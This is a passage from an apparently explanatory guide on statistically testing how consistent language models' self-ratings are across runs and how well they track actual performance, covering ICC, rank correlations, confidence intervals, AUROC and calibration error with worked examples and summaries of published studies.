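consistency ICC = answers / (answers + remainder)

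absolute-agreement ICC = answers / (answers + runs + remainder)

In runs 1 and 2, the variance between answers is 3.5. The run averages are 6.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 8. The remainder is zero because every rating fell by 4. The consistency ICC is 3.5/3.5, or 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 3.5/(3.5 + 8), or 0.30.

An auditor with a fixed pass mark needs absolute agreement, because a run that is four points too low will reject good work. Consistency is enough if a person always checks the ten lowest-rated answers in a batch, as long as all the ratings in the batch come from the same run.

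The following table gives all the measures for the example. The Spearman figure for all three runs is the average over pairs of runs.

| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 17% | 6% |
| Mean absolute difference | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Same verdict, pass mark 6 | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Fleiss' kappa for the verdicts | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
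| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | −0.06 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Run 3 looks closer to run 1 than run 2 does on the first five measures, because it has the same average as run 1, but much further away on the last four. Run 2's error is still less damaging. A tester who knew that its ratings were four points low could add four points to each and recover run 1 exactly. No such correction would fix run 3, because its ratings are matched to the wrong answers.

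The ICC also depends on how much the ratings differ from one answer to another. If a model rates all its answers between 92 and 96, and each rating moves by a point or two between runs, the ICC will be low even though the ratings hardly change. Adding a few absurd answers that the model always rates 5 would raise the ICC without making the other ratings any steadier. If a model gives every answer a 10 in every run, the ICC is undefined because the ratings don't vary. Researchers should therefore always report the mean absolute difference alongside the ICC.

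### Splitting the variation further

In a test with several answers to each problem, "differences between answers" covers two things. Some problems look easier than others, and some attempts at the same problem look better than others. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, provides a way to separate them. The method is easiest to follow with a small set of ratings:

| Problem | Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
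|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | Second | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | First | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | Second | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | First | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Second | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The overall average is 6. The tester works out how much of the squared distance from that average comes from each source, and divides by the number of independent comparisons to get a "mean square":

1. **Problems.** The three problems average 8, 6 and 4, so their squared distances from 6 are 4, 0 and 4. Each problem has four ratings, which makes 32. Three problems allow two independent comparisons, so the mean square is 16.
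2. **Answers to the same problem.** The answers' averages lie 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 from the average for their problem. The squares add up to 4.5, and with two ratings per answer the total is 9. Each of the three problems allows one comparison, so the mean square is 3.
3. **Runs.** The runs average 7 and 5, each 1 away from 6. Over twelve ratings this makes 12, with one comparison, so the mean square is 12.
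4. **Remainder.** The squared distances of all twelve ratings from 6 add up to 58. The first three sources account for 53, leaving 5. Five comparisons remain, so the mean square is 1.

Random variation inflates the mean squares for problems, answers and runs, so the tester has to subtract it from each and then divide the result by the number of ratings in each average.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
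|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | (16 − 3) / 4 | 3.25 | 46% |
| Answers to the same problem | (3 − 1) / 2 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Runs | (12 − 1) / 6 | 1.83 | 26% |
| Remainder | 1 | 1.00 | 14% |

Over all the answers, the consistency ICC is (3.25 + 1) / (3.25 + 1 + 1), or 0.81, which most researchers would call good. But most of the stable variation comes from differences between problems. For attempts at the same problem, the ICC is only 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. The model's self-ratings are much more stable in showing which problems look hard than in showing which attempt at a problem is better. An auditor that has to choose between attempts needs stable ratings within each problem, and the ordinary ICC doesn't show that they are lacking here.

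The variances also give an error margin in points. The run and remainder variances add up to 2.83. The square root of that is about 1.7, so a single rating will typically lie about 1.7 points from the average rating the model would give the same answer over many runs.

The remainder combines two things, a change in how the model rates a particular answer in one run and the randomness of a single reply. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains for benchmark scores, only repeated trials of the same combination can separate the two. Here, the tester would need to ask for each rating twice within a run. The estimated variance for a source may also be negative, as it is for runs if the tester compares only runs 1 and 3 of the earlier example. Small samples cause this, and testers usually report the variance as zero.

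Two runs are too few to estimate reliably how much runs differ, and even five give only a rough estimate. A small set of answers also makes the estimate uncertain. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, where each judge scored 18 counselling transcripts three times, Claude Opus 4.8 had an ICC of 0.86 on one scale, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.94. To get such an interval for self-ratings, the tester can draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the answers and ratings for each, recalculate the ICC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those ICCs.

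All these calculations treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption with a statistical model from educational testing. Seven judges rated the same items under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The statistical model estimates one underlying quality for each item and a separate set of thresholds between adjacent ratings for each prompt version. Reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates, and values of 0.7 or more count as acceptable in the paper. A separate measure shows how much the results depend on the prompt version. Low reliability means the main problem is the judge itself.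 If reliability is acceptable but the results depend too much on the prompt version, the main problem is the wording. A tester could apply the same statistical model to repeated runs, but it needs examples of every rating on the scale, and a language model that uses only three or four numbers may not supply them.

### A high ICC with a low kappa

Published ICCs often describe the average of several runs, which is always steadier than a single run. The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two:

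ICC of an average of k runs = k × single ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × single ICC)

In the counselling study, GPT-5.5 had an ICC of 0.85 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of three. For the human experts, the ICC was 0.20 for one expert and 0.79 for a panel of fifteen, a far larger difference. A reader who sees only the higher figure may think a single rating is that reliable.

This explains most of a puzzling result from medical education. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 short case summaries by medical students. The rubric had six criteria, two marked 0 or 1 and four marked 0, 1 or 2. Each model marked every summary five times under each of four prompts, at temperature 0. The table shows some of the results, with the ICC for a single run calculated from the published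 figure.

| Model and prompt | Published ICC (average of five runs) | ICC for one run | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large, no examples | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Mistral 7B's ICC of 0.88 and kappa of 0.32 are both correct. They differ partly because the ICC describes the average of five marks, while kappa compares single marks. If a summary lies on the border between 1 and 2, the model may give it either mark on a single run, but the average of five marks should stay near 1.5. When both statistics refer to single marks, the gap shrinks from 0.56 to 0.27. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because kappa treats a change from 1 to 2 as a complete disagreement, just like a change from 0 to 2, while the ICC penalises the smaller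 change less.

Stadler and colleagues instead suggest that the gap reflects a systematic bias, with the models' scale anchored differently from the experts'. This can't be right as it stands, because neither statistic uses the experts' marks. A model that marked one point too high in every run would have the same ICC and kappa as one with no bias. A shift between runs would not explain the gap either, since the form of ICC they used counts such shifts as error.

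The single-run figure is the right one for judging an auditor that rates each answer once. How many ratings are worth averaging depends on the cost of running the model and on what causes the instability.

### What repeated self-ratings show

The largest direct test of repeated self-ratings uses models that are now old. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions in six rounds, the last five between December 2024 and February 2025. The prompts stayed the same, but the order of the questions changed. In every round, the models gave a new answer to each question and stated how likely it was to be correct.

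| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in each round | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Accuracy in each round | 0.35 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Questions answered rightly in all six rounds or wrongly in all six | 87.6% | 92.3% |
| Carry-over of confidence from one round to the next | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Both models' average ratings were almost perfectly stable, though GPT-3.5's were far too high for its accuracy. The last row shows how stable the ratings were for individual questions. When GPT-3.5 rated one answer 10 points higher than another on a 100-point scale, the gap averaged only 6 points in the next round. For GPT-4o, it averaged about 8.

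Individual ratings changed little between rounds. For GPT-3.5, the change in a question's rating had a standard deviation of about 4 points. But the ratings for different questions had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so the changes between rounds were nearly as large as the differences between questions. A user with a pass mark of 50 would have seen no instability, because nearly every rating was far above it. With a pass mark of 94, many verdicts would have changed. Some of these changes may have followed changes in the answers, although the models were consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions.

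Newer studies of self-ratings also change the wording or format of the request between ratings, so they do not isolate the effect of repetition. Meyer and colleagues tested changes in wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also correlated the confidence ratings that models gave under differently phrased requests, and found that larger models were more consistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues changed the format of their questionnaire and found high ICCs, at least 0.90 for confidence. This suggests that some recent models repeat their self-ratings much better than GPT-3.5 did, though the comparison covered only four models.

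*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a related test using personality questionnaires, which do not involve rating answers. Fifty models received three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts. Their first and second replies matched exactly in 70.5% of cases, but the correlation between them was only 0.55. For another 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average replies had a correlation of 0.92. Individual replies varied while the averages held steady, much as in the six-round test.

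### Whether the reasons are stable too

An auditor often has to explain its verdict, and its reasons may change between runs even when the verdict stays the same. Shergadwala tested this with 320 performance reviews and career statements written by four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. The same four models then acted as judges, each checking all 320 documents against a list of yes-or-no questions and giving a short reason for every verdict. They repeated these checks 90 times at a temperature of 0. The published averages do not separate a model's verdicts on its own documents from its verdicts on the others'.

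To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala used software to extract the core of each one, such as a number or a quoted phrase, and group nearly identical ones. The score is the share of runs that fall into the largest group. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, on both objective and subjective questions, but the reasons were less consistent.

| Question for the judge | Stability of the reasons |
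|---|---|
| Does the review stay within 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

The judges' word counts usually varied between runs. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and conclude each time that the review was within the 200-word limit. At most one of those counts can be right, but the verdict may still be correct because both are under the limit. This probably explains why the verdicts were so stable despite the inconsistent counting. A miscount of ten words could change the verdict on a document close to the limit. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for checks of this kind.

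The low scores on subjective questions are weaker evidence of a fault, because a judge may give different but equally sound reasons across runs. For example, it may cite "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in the next. The grouping was also so strict that it separated explanations that differed mainly in wording.

Testers can ask the model for a reason with each rating, as long as the request is the same in every run, and then read the reasons for a sample of rejected answers. If a model rejects its own solution five times and names the same arithmetic error each time, a reviewer knows where to look. The flip rate is also zero when the model names a different fault each time, but then the reviewer has to check the whole solution.

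## Calculating whether self-ratings follow actual performance

Steady ratings are useful only if better answers get higher ratings. To check this, the tester compares each run's ratings with the marker's scores, usually by Spearman's rank correlation. The earlier calculations compared one run's ratings with another's.

### Spearman's coefficient step by step

The method is the same as for comparing two runs, with the actual scores in place of one run's ratings. Run 3 of the running example works out like this, where d is again the difference between an answer's two ranks:

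| Answer | Actual score | Rank | Self-rating, run 3 | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

For run 3, the squared differences add up to 32 and the coefficient is 0.09. This is the same as the coefficient between runs 1 and 3, because run 1 has the answers in the right order. The ratings in run 3 are therefore almost useless for telling which answers are better. In runs 1 and 2, every d is zero and the coefficient is 1. If a model ranked the six answers in exactly the wrong order, the squared differences would add up to 70 and the coefficient would be −1.

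*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) uses Spearman's coefficient, which compares only rank order, because its models score articles and those scores are useful only for ranking the articles.

### Ties and constant ratings

Self-ratings usually contain many ties, which the short formula doesn't allow for. The full method gives tied answers the average of their ranks, then calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks.

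The short formula and the full method can give very different results. Suppose the model rates A, the best of six answers, 4 and rates each of the others 9. The five tied answers share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets rank 3, and A gets rank 6. The short formula gives −0.14, which suggests little association between ratings and performance. The full method gives −0.65, because the model rated the best answer below all the others and made no other distinction.

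If the model rates every answer 9 and the answers' actual scores all differ, the short formula gives exactly 0.5, regardless of the number of answers. A tester who used it would report a moderate correlation for ratings that contain no information. With the full method, the coefficient is undefined, because the ratings' ranks don't vary and the calculation divides zero by zero.

Models sometimes give nearly constant ratings. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers to one set of science questions a confidence of 100. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour, gives constant predictions a score of zero. That is reasonable for ranking models, because a constant rating doesn't help in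 choosing between answers. The tester should still report how many runs had constant ratings. Leaving those runs out would raise the average and hide the failure.

Kendall's tau-b is an alternative that counts pairs of answers:

tau-b = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / √(pairs with different ratings × pairs with different actual scores)

The six answers form 15 pairs. Run 3 has 8 in the right order and 7 in the wrong order, so tau-b is (8 − 7)/15, or 0.07. Tau-b is easier to explain than Spearman's coefficient, but its values are usually closer to zero, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't suit the other.

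Ties can keep both coefficients below 1 even when the model puts no pair in the wrong order. If it rates F, the worst answer, 4 and the other five answers 9, Spearman's coefficient is 0.65 and tau-b is 0.58. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) treats this as a defect and prefers Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs and would be 1 here. Gamma is too generous for an auditor, because the model failed to distinguish between the answers in 10 of the 15 pairs, and a user who needed to choose between B and E would have got no help.

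### Offset and pooled runs

A model that rated every answer exactly four points too low would have a Spearman coefficient of 1. The tester therefore needs to report the offset beside it, separately for each run:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's coefficient with actual scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Offset | +1.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Average distance between rating and actual score | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

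Run 3's self-ratings are slightly closer to actual performance on average than run 2's, but most of run 2's error is a constant shift, which is easy to correct.

Pooling all the runs into one list and calculating a single coefficient can hide how well the model orders answers within each run. Runs 1 and 2 together give 12 pairs of ratings and actual scores and a coefficient of 0.62, although both runs order the answers perfectly. The four-point drop in ratings from run 1 to run 2 causes the whole loss. For example, the best answer's rating of 5 in run 2 ties with the rating of 5 that E, one of the worst answers, got in run 1. Someone who saw only the 0.62 would conclude that the model often confuses good answers with bad ones, when it actually changes how strictly it rates. Adding run 3 lowers the pooled coefficient to 0.44.

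Pooling can also make a model look better at rating itself than it is. Suppose a model scores 10, 9 and 8 on three easy problems but rates its answers 8, 9 and 10, and scores 3, 2 and 1 on three hard ones but rates those answers 1, 2 and 3. Within each group, the ratings are in exactly the reverse order, so the coefficient is −1. Over all six problems it is +0.54, because the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

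The tester should therefore calculate one coefficient per run and report the average with the range. In the example the average is 0.70 and the range is 0.09 to 1.00. The average alone suggests a fairly good auditor, while the range shows that one run in three was useless. (Averaging each answer's ratings over the runs before correlating them tests the averaged rating, not a single one.)

A tester who needs a single figure can first remove the differences between runs. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a method for people measured several times. In effect, it subtracts each person's own averages from both measurements and correlates what is left. In the paper's invented example of ten people with five measurements each, this method gives a correlation of 0.96, while averaging each person's data first gives 0.13. If we treat each run as a person, the method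 gives 0.995 for runs 1 and 2 together. This is slightly below 1 because the method uses the ratings themselves, not their ranks, and the ratings are not spaced exactly like the scores.

The same subtraction by problem shows whether the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. When each problem has only two or three answers, a simpler method is to take every pair of answers to the same problem with different actual scores and calculate the share in which the better answer has the higher rating, counting tied ratings as half. In the earlier example of three stored answers, the actual scores were 9, 4 and 8 and the average ratings were 8, 8 and 5. The ratings put one pair in the right order, one in the wrong order and tie on the third, so the share is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

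### How instability lowers the correlation

Unstable ratings can't follow actual scores closely, even if the model's judgement is good on average. A rating consists of the average the model would give that answer over many runs, plus a random deviation in this run. The deviations are unrelated to quality, so they add nothing to the shared movement of ratings and scores. But they do make the ratings more spread out, and a correlation is the shared movement divided by the spread. Noise in the marking has the same effect. The result is the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to Spearman:

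observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of actual scores)

The reliability of the ratings is the consistency ICC for a single run, and the reliability of the actual scores is the corresponding figure for the markers. If the underlying correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the ratings and 0.9 for the scores, the observed correlation should be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54. Even if the model's average judgement were perfect, the observed correlation would be only about 0.67.

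Strictly, the formula applies to Pearson correlations. For rank correlations it is an approximation, and a poor one if there are many ties.

The loss depends heavily on how people use the model. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT models rated metaphors for qualities such as familiarity in two independent sessions. The two sessions' ratings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 when the models were used through the API, but at 0.66 to 0.91 when GPT-4o-mini was used through the ChatGPT website. If performance were marked without error, a true correlation of 0.8 between self-ratings and performance would be measured as about 0.80 at a reliability of 0.99, but as 0.65 at a reliability of 0.66. The models in this study rated other people's phrases, so the figures may differ when a model rates its own answers.

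The formula can help explain a low correlation. For example, the observed correlation might be 0.30 and the markers' reliability 0.9. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.95, the underlying correlation is about 0.32, so the model is consistently wrong and repeating the ratings won't help. If their reliability is 0.25, the underlying correlation is about 0.63, and averaging repeated ratings may recover much of it. The two judges that Tiwari tested fit the first case, because they repeated nearly all their scores exactly.

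Corrected values are too uncertain to report as the main result. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The values vary this much because the correction divides by a small and poorly estimated reliability, which magnifies every error.

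The formula also assumes that errors in the ratings are uncorrelated with errors in the scores. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* finds that when this assumption is false, the errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it. In self-evaluation, the errors can be correlated when the model under test, or a closely related model, grades the answers.

### How certain the coefficient is

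A coefficient from a small test could easily have come out very differently. To calculate a confidence interval, the tester first stretches the coefficient r onto an unbounded scale by the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), because sampling errors are lopsided when r is near 1. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error for Spearman's coefficient. The usual formula based on their work, which also appears in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, is:

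standard error of z = √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

Here n is the number of independent items. For r = 0.70 and n = 30, z is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.215. The 95% interval for z is 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.215, or 0.446 to 1.288. Converting back to r gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.86. An older version of the formula leaves out the r²/2 term and gives slightly narrower intervals.

| Independent items | 95% interval for a coefficient of 0.70 | Older version |
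|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.42 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With ten items, a coefficient of 0.70 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. Even with 30 items, the same coefficient doesn't distinguish a mediocre auditor from a good one.

Even these intervals are approximate. Pohle and colleagues point out that earlier research found such formulas inaccurate, and that ties change the true margin of error. They derive intervals that allow for ties and provide R software to calculate them. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* compares methods on data with only a few distinct values, such as job-satisfaction ratings. The approximation in one common software package differed considerably from the exact theory, but bootstrapping, which recalculates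 the coefficient on many resampled versions of the data, came close to it. Intervals from very small samples are still wide. In simulations with ten observations and true correlations of 0.5 or less, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that nearly all the bootstrap methods gave 95% intervals averaging more than 1 wide, which is more than half the coefficient's full range of −1 to 1.

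#### Why three runs of ten problems are not 30 items

Three runs of ten problems give 30 pairs of ratings and scores, so it is easy to enter n = 30 in the formula by mistake. In rescoring, this counts each actual score three times. If the model happens to rate one difficult answer accurately, it will probably do so in all three runs, and one success will be counted as three. Using n = 30 gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.86, when the evidence may support little more than 0.04 to 0.93. Re-answering helps somewhat because the answers can differ, but the runs still cover only ten problems.

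*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, gives the name "pseudoreplication" to this mistake and quotes a formula from survey research for its size:

design effect = 1 + correlation within a group × (group size − 1)

If the results for the same problem have a correlation of 0.8 across three runs, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6. Thirty results then carry about as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones (30/2.6). The formula is for averages, so it is only a guide for a rank correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the two extremes, in which perfectly correlated results within a group count as one observation and uncorrelated results each count separately.

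Bootstrapping by problem, the resampling method described for the ICC, deals with this without a formula. In each resample, the tester keeps each problem's actual scores with its answers and ratings, calculates Spearman's coefficient within each run, and averages the coefficients across runs. The middle 95% of the averages from all resamples gives the confidence interval.

To compare two prompts or two models on the same problems, the tester uses the same resampled groups for both and calculates the interval for the difference between them. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups. Resampling individual ratings instead would make the interval too narrow.

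The 100 problems in the plan above are enough for this method to give a useful interval, but ten would be too few, however many times the model answers them. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, which understates margins of error when there are fewer groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard intervals for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points, including those with grouped questions.

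Confidence intervals don't account for marking errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) initially reported a correlation of −1.00 between four small models' accuracy and how well their answer probabilities indicated correctness. But the marking program had rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, the correlation was −0.80 on the same questions and 0.00 on a second set. The original −1.00 was already weak evidence, because with only four models, one in 24 random orderings would produce it.

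### AUROC and calibration error

When answers are simply right or wrong, AUROC usually serves better than Spearman's coefficient. The two then carry nearly the same information, but Spearman's also depends on accuracy. If few ratings are tied, the link is approximately:

Spearman's coefficient = 3.46 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)) × (AUROC − 0.5)

If a model rates every right answer above every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 at any accuracy, but its Spearman coefficient is 0.87 when half the answers are right and 0.52 when 90% are. A Spearman threshold chosen for work scored on a scale therefore can't be used for right-or-wrong answers.

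Calibration error instead measures how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, such as whether it is right 80% of the time when it gives a confidence of 80%. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 90% and gets 35 of them right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 60% and gets 30 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.10. The model's AUROC is only 0.55, because its accuracy was 70% on the answers with higher confidence and 60% on the rest.

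A model can score very well on either measure and very badly on the other. Cacioli describes a model that states 90% confidence for every answer and gets 90% right. Its calibration error is zero, but its ratings are no help in finding its mistakes because they are all the same. Another model, with an accuracy of 80%, states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, yet a user could find every mistake by checking the answers rated 60%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a person is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one.

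| Measure | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's coefficient | Do better answers get higher ratings? | Ratings that are all too high or too low |
| AUROC | Does a right answer usually get a higher rating than a wrong one? | The same, and differences in quality among right answers |
| Offset | Are the ratings too high or too low on average? | Whether the ratings are on the right answers |
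| Calibration error | Can a user take a stated 80% literally? | Whether the ratings vary enough to be useful |

Calibration error requires ratings that represent probabilities. For rubric marks, the equivalent check is whether answers the model rates 8 earn an average mark of about 8. Calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped, and with few answers, some groups may contain only one or two.

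Like other measures of discrimination described earlier, AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier. To account for this, Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the task performance that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual performance gives the share of the available information that the ratings reflect. On three tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium all had ratios above 0.5 but below the ideal of 1.

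This measure requires a task with two alternatives, so it doesn't suit most tests of self-evaluation. Cacioli applied it to open-ended questions in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew those results, because the ratio for such questions is near 1 whatever the model does. For most testers, it is more practical to compare AUROCs only between models or prompts with similar accuracy.

### Repeated confidence ratings on ultrasound cases

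Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, calculated Spearman's coefficient, AUROC and calibration error on repeated self-ratings. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean medical society, each with images and a short history. Every model answered each case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated its confidence from 0% to 100% each time, so this was re-answering. The researchers then correlated several measures of confidence with whether the answer was right:

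| Model | Accuracy, first answer | First self-rating | Average self-rating | Share of runs giving the most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The average self-rating covers only the runs that gave the most common answer. For the combined score, each answer's share of the runs is multiplied by the average confidence in it, and the highest result is used. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48.

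None of the self-ratings strongly predicted correctness. For Gemini and GPT-5, counting how often the model repeated its answer was a better predictor than asking how sure it was. The combined score did best for three of the four models, but the researchers devised it after seeing these data and say it needs testing on other cases.

A single self-rating looked better than the average for GPT-5 and Claude and worse for Gemini. Han and colleagues suspect chance, and Claude's results support this because its coefficients of 0.36 and 0.23 have overlapping 95% intervals (0.17 to 0.53 and 0.03 to 0.42). The ratings also apply to different answers, since the single rating is for the first answer and the average is for the most common one.

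Most of the coefficients are low partly because each answer is marked only right or wrong. GPT-5's combined score has an AUROC of 0.767. At an accuracy of about 68%, the conversion formula turns this into 0.43, exactly the coefficient in the table. On the researchers' scale, that is a "moderate" correlation. The AUROC is easier to interpret, since it means that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one about three times in four.

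The results for the first self-rating also show why calibration error can't replace AUROC. Gemini had a lower (better) calibration error than Claude, 0.21 versus 0.34, but its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, while Claude's was 0.71. Gemini's calibration error was lower largely because it was right more often. A model with Gemini's accuracy that rated itself 95% every time would also have a calibration error of 0.21.

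Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first 5, 10 and 15 answers to each case. For Gemini, the correlation between the share of runs giving the most common answer and correctness was 0.35 with 5 repetitions and just over 0.5 with 15. Its combined score rose from 0.32 to 0.46. GPT-5's combined score showed no such rise, staying between 0.40 and 0.51. The researchers conclude that about ten repetitions are enough to stabilise the results. Further repetitions make the estimates for these 94 cases more precise but don't narrow the uncertainty about other cases. At 20 repetitions, Gemini's best coefficient still had an interval from 0.35 to 0.65.

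### Correctness or willingness to commit

A self-rating that correlates only weakly with correctness may still correlate strongly with something else, such as whether the model stands by its answer. Kumaran tested this with eight models, which answered questions and then rated their confidence in a separate step. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose between giving it to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice until after they had given their ratings.

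Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would commit to it. The AUROC for commitment averaged 0.16 higher over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The gap was about as large for models that reason at length before answering as for those that don't. The ratings still carried some information about correctness, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.77.

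The gap alone doesn't prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model withheld every answer with a confidence below 60, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, even if they were poor estimates of correctness. To separate the two explanations, Kumaran used the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the answer options. In the four models that didn't reason at length, these probabilities predicted correctness better than the stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence whatever it shared with these probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

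This is good evidence for a separate component if the internal probabilities capture most of the information the model has about its answer. That is less likely to be true for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of steps. For these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the internal probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4's internal activity just after the model had answered, before it saw the later choice to commit or withhold. The classifier predicted whether the model would commit with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity in a direction linked to low stated confidence, the model withheld more answers, so the link is causal, at least in this model.

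A tester who checks self-ratings against the model's own accept-or-reject decisions will therefore overestimate how well the ratings track correctness. The decisions do contain some information about correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set, but sometimes by only three percentage points. To see how much of a rating reflects commitment, the tester can also ask the model whether it would submit or withhold each answer, then calculate one AUROC for how well the ratings predict that decision and another for how well they predict correctness. If the first is 0.85 and the second is 0.65, only the 0.65 is evidence that the ratings can find mistakes.

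## A published test of six models, recalculated

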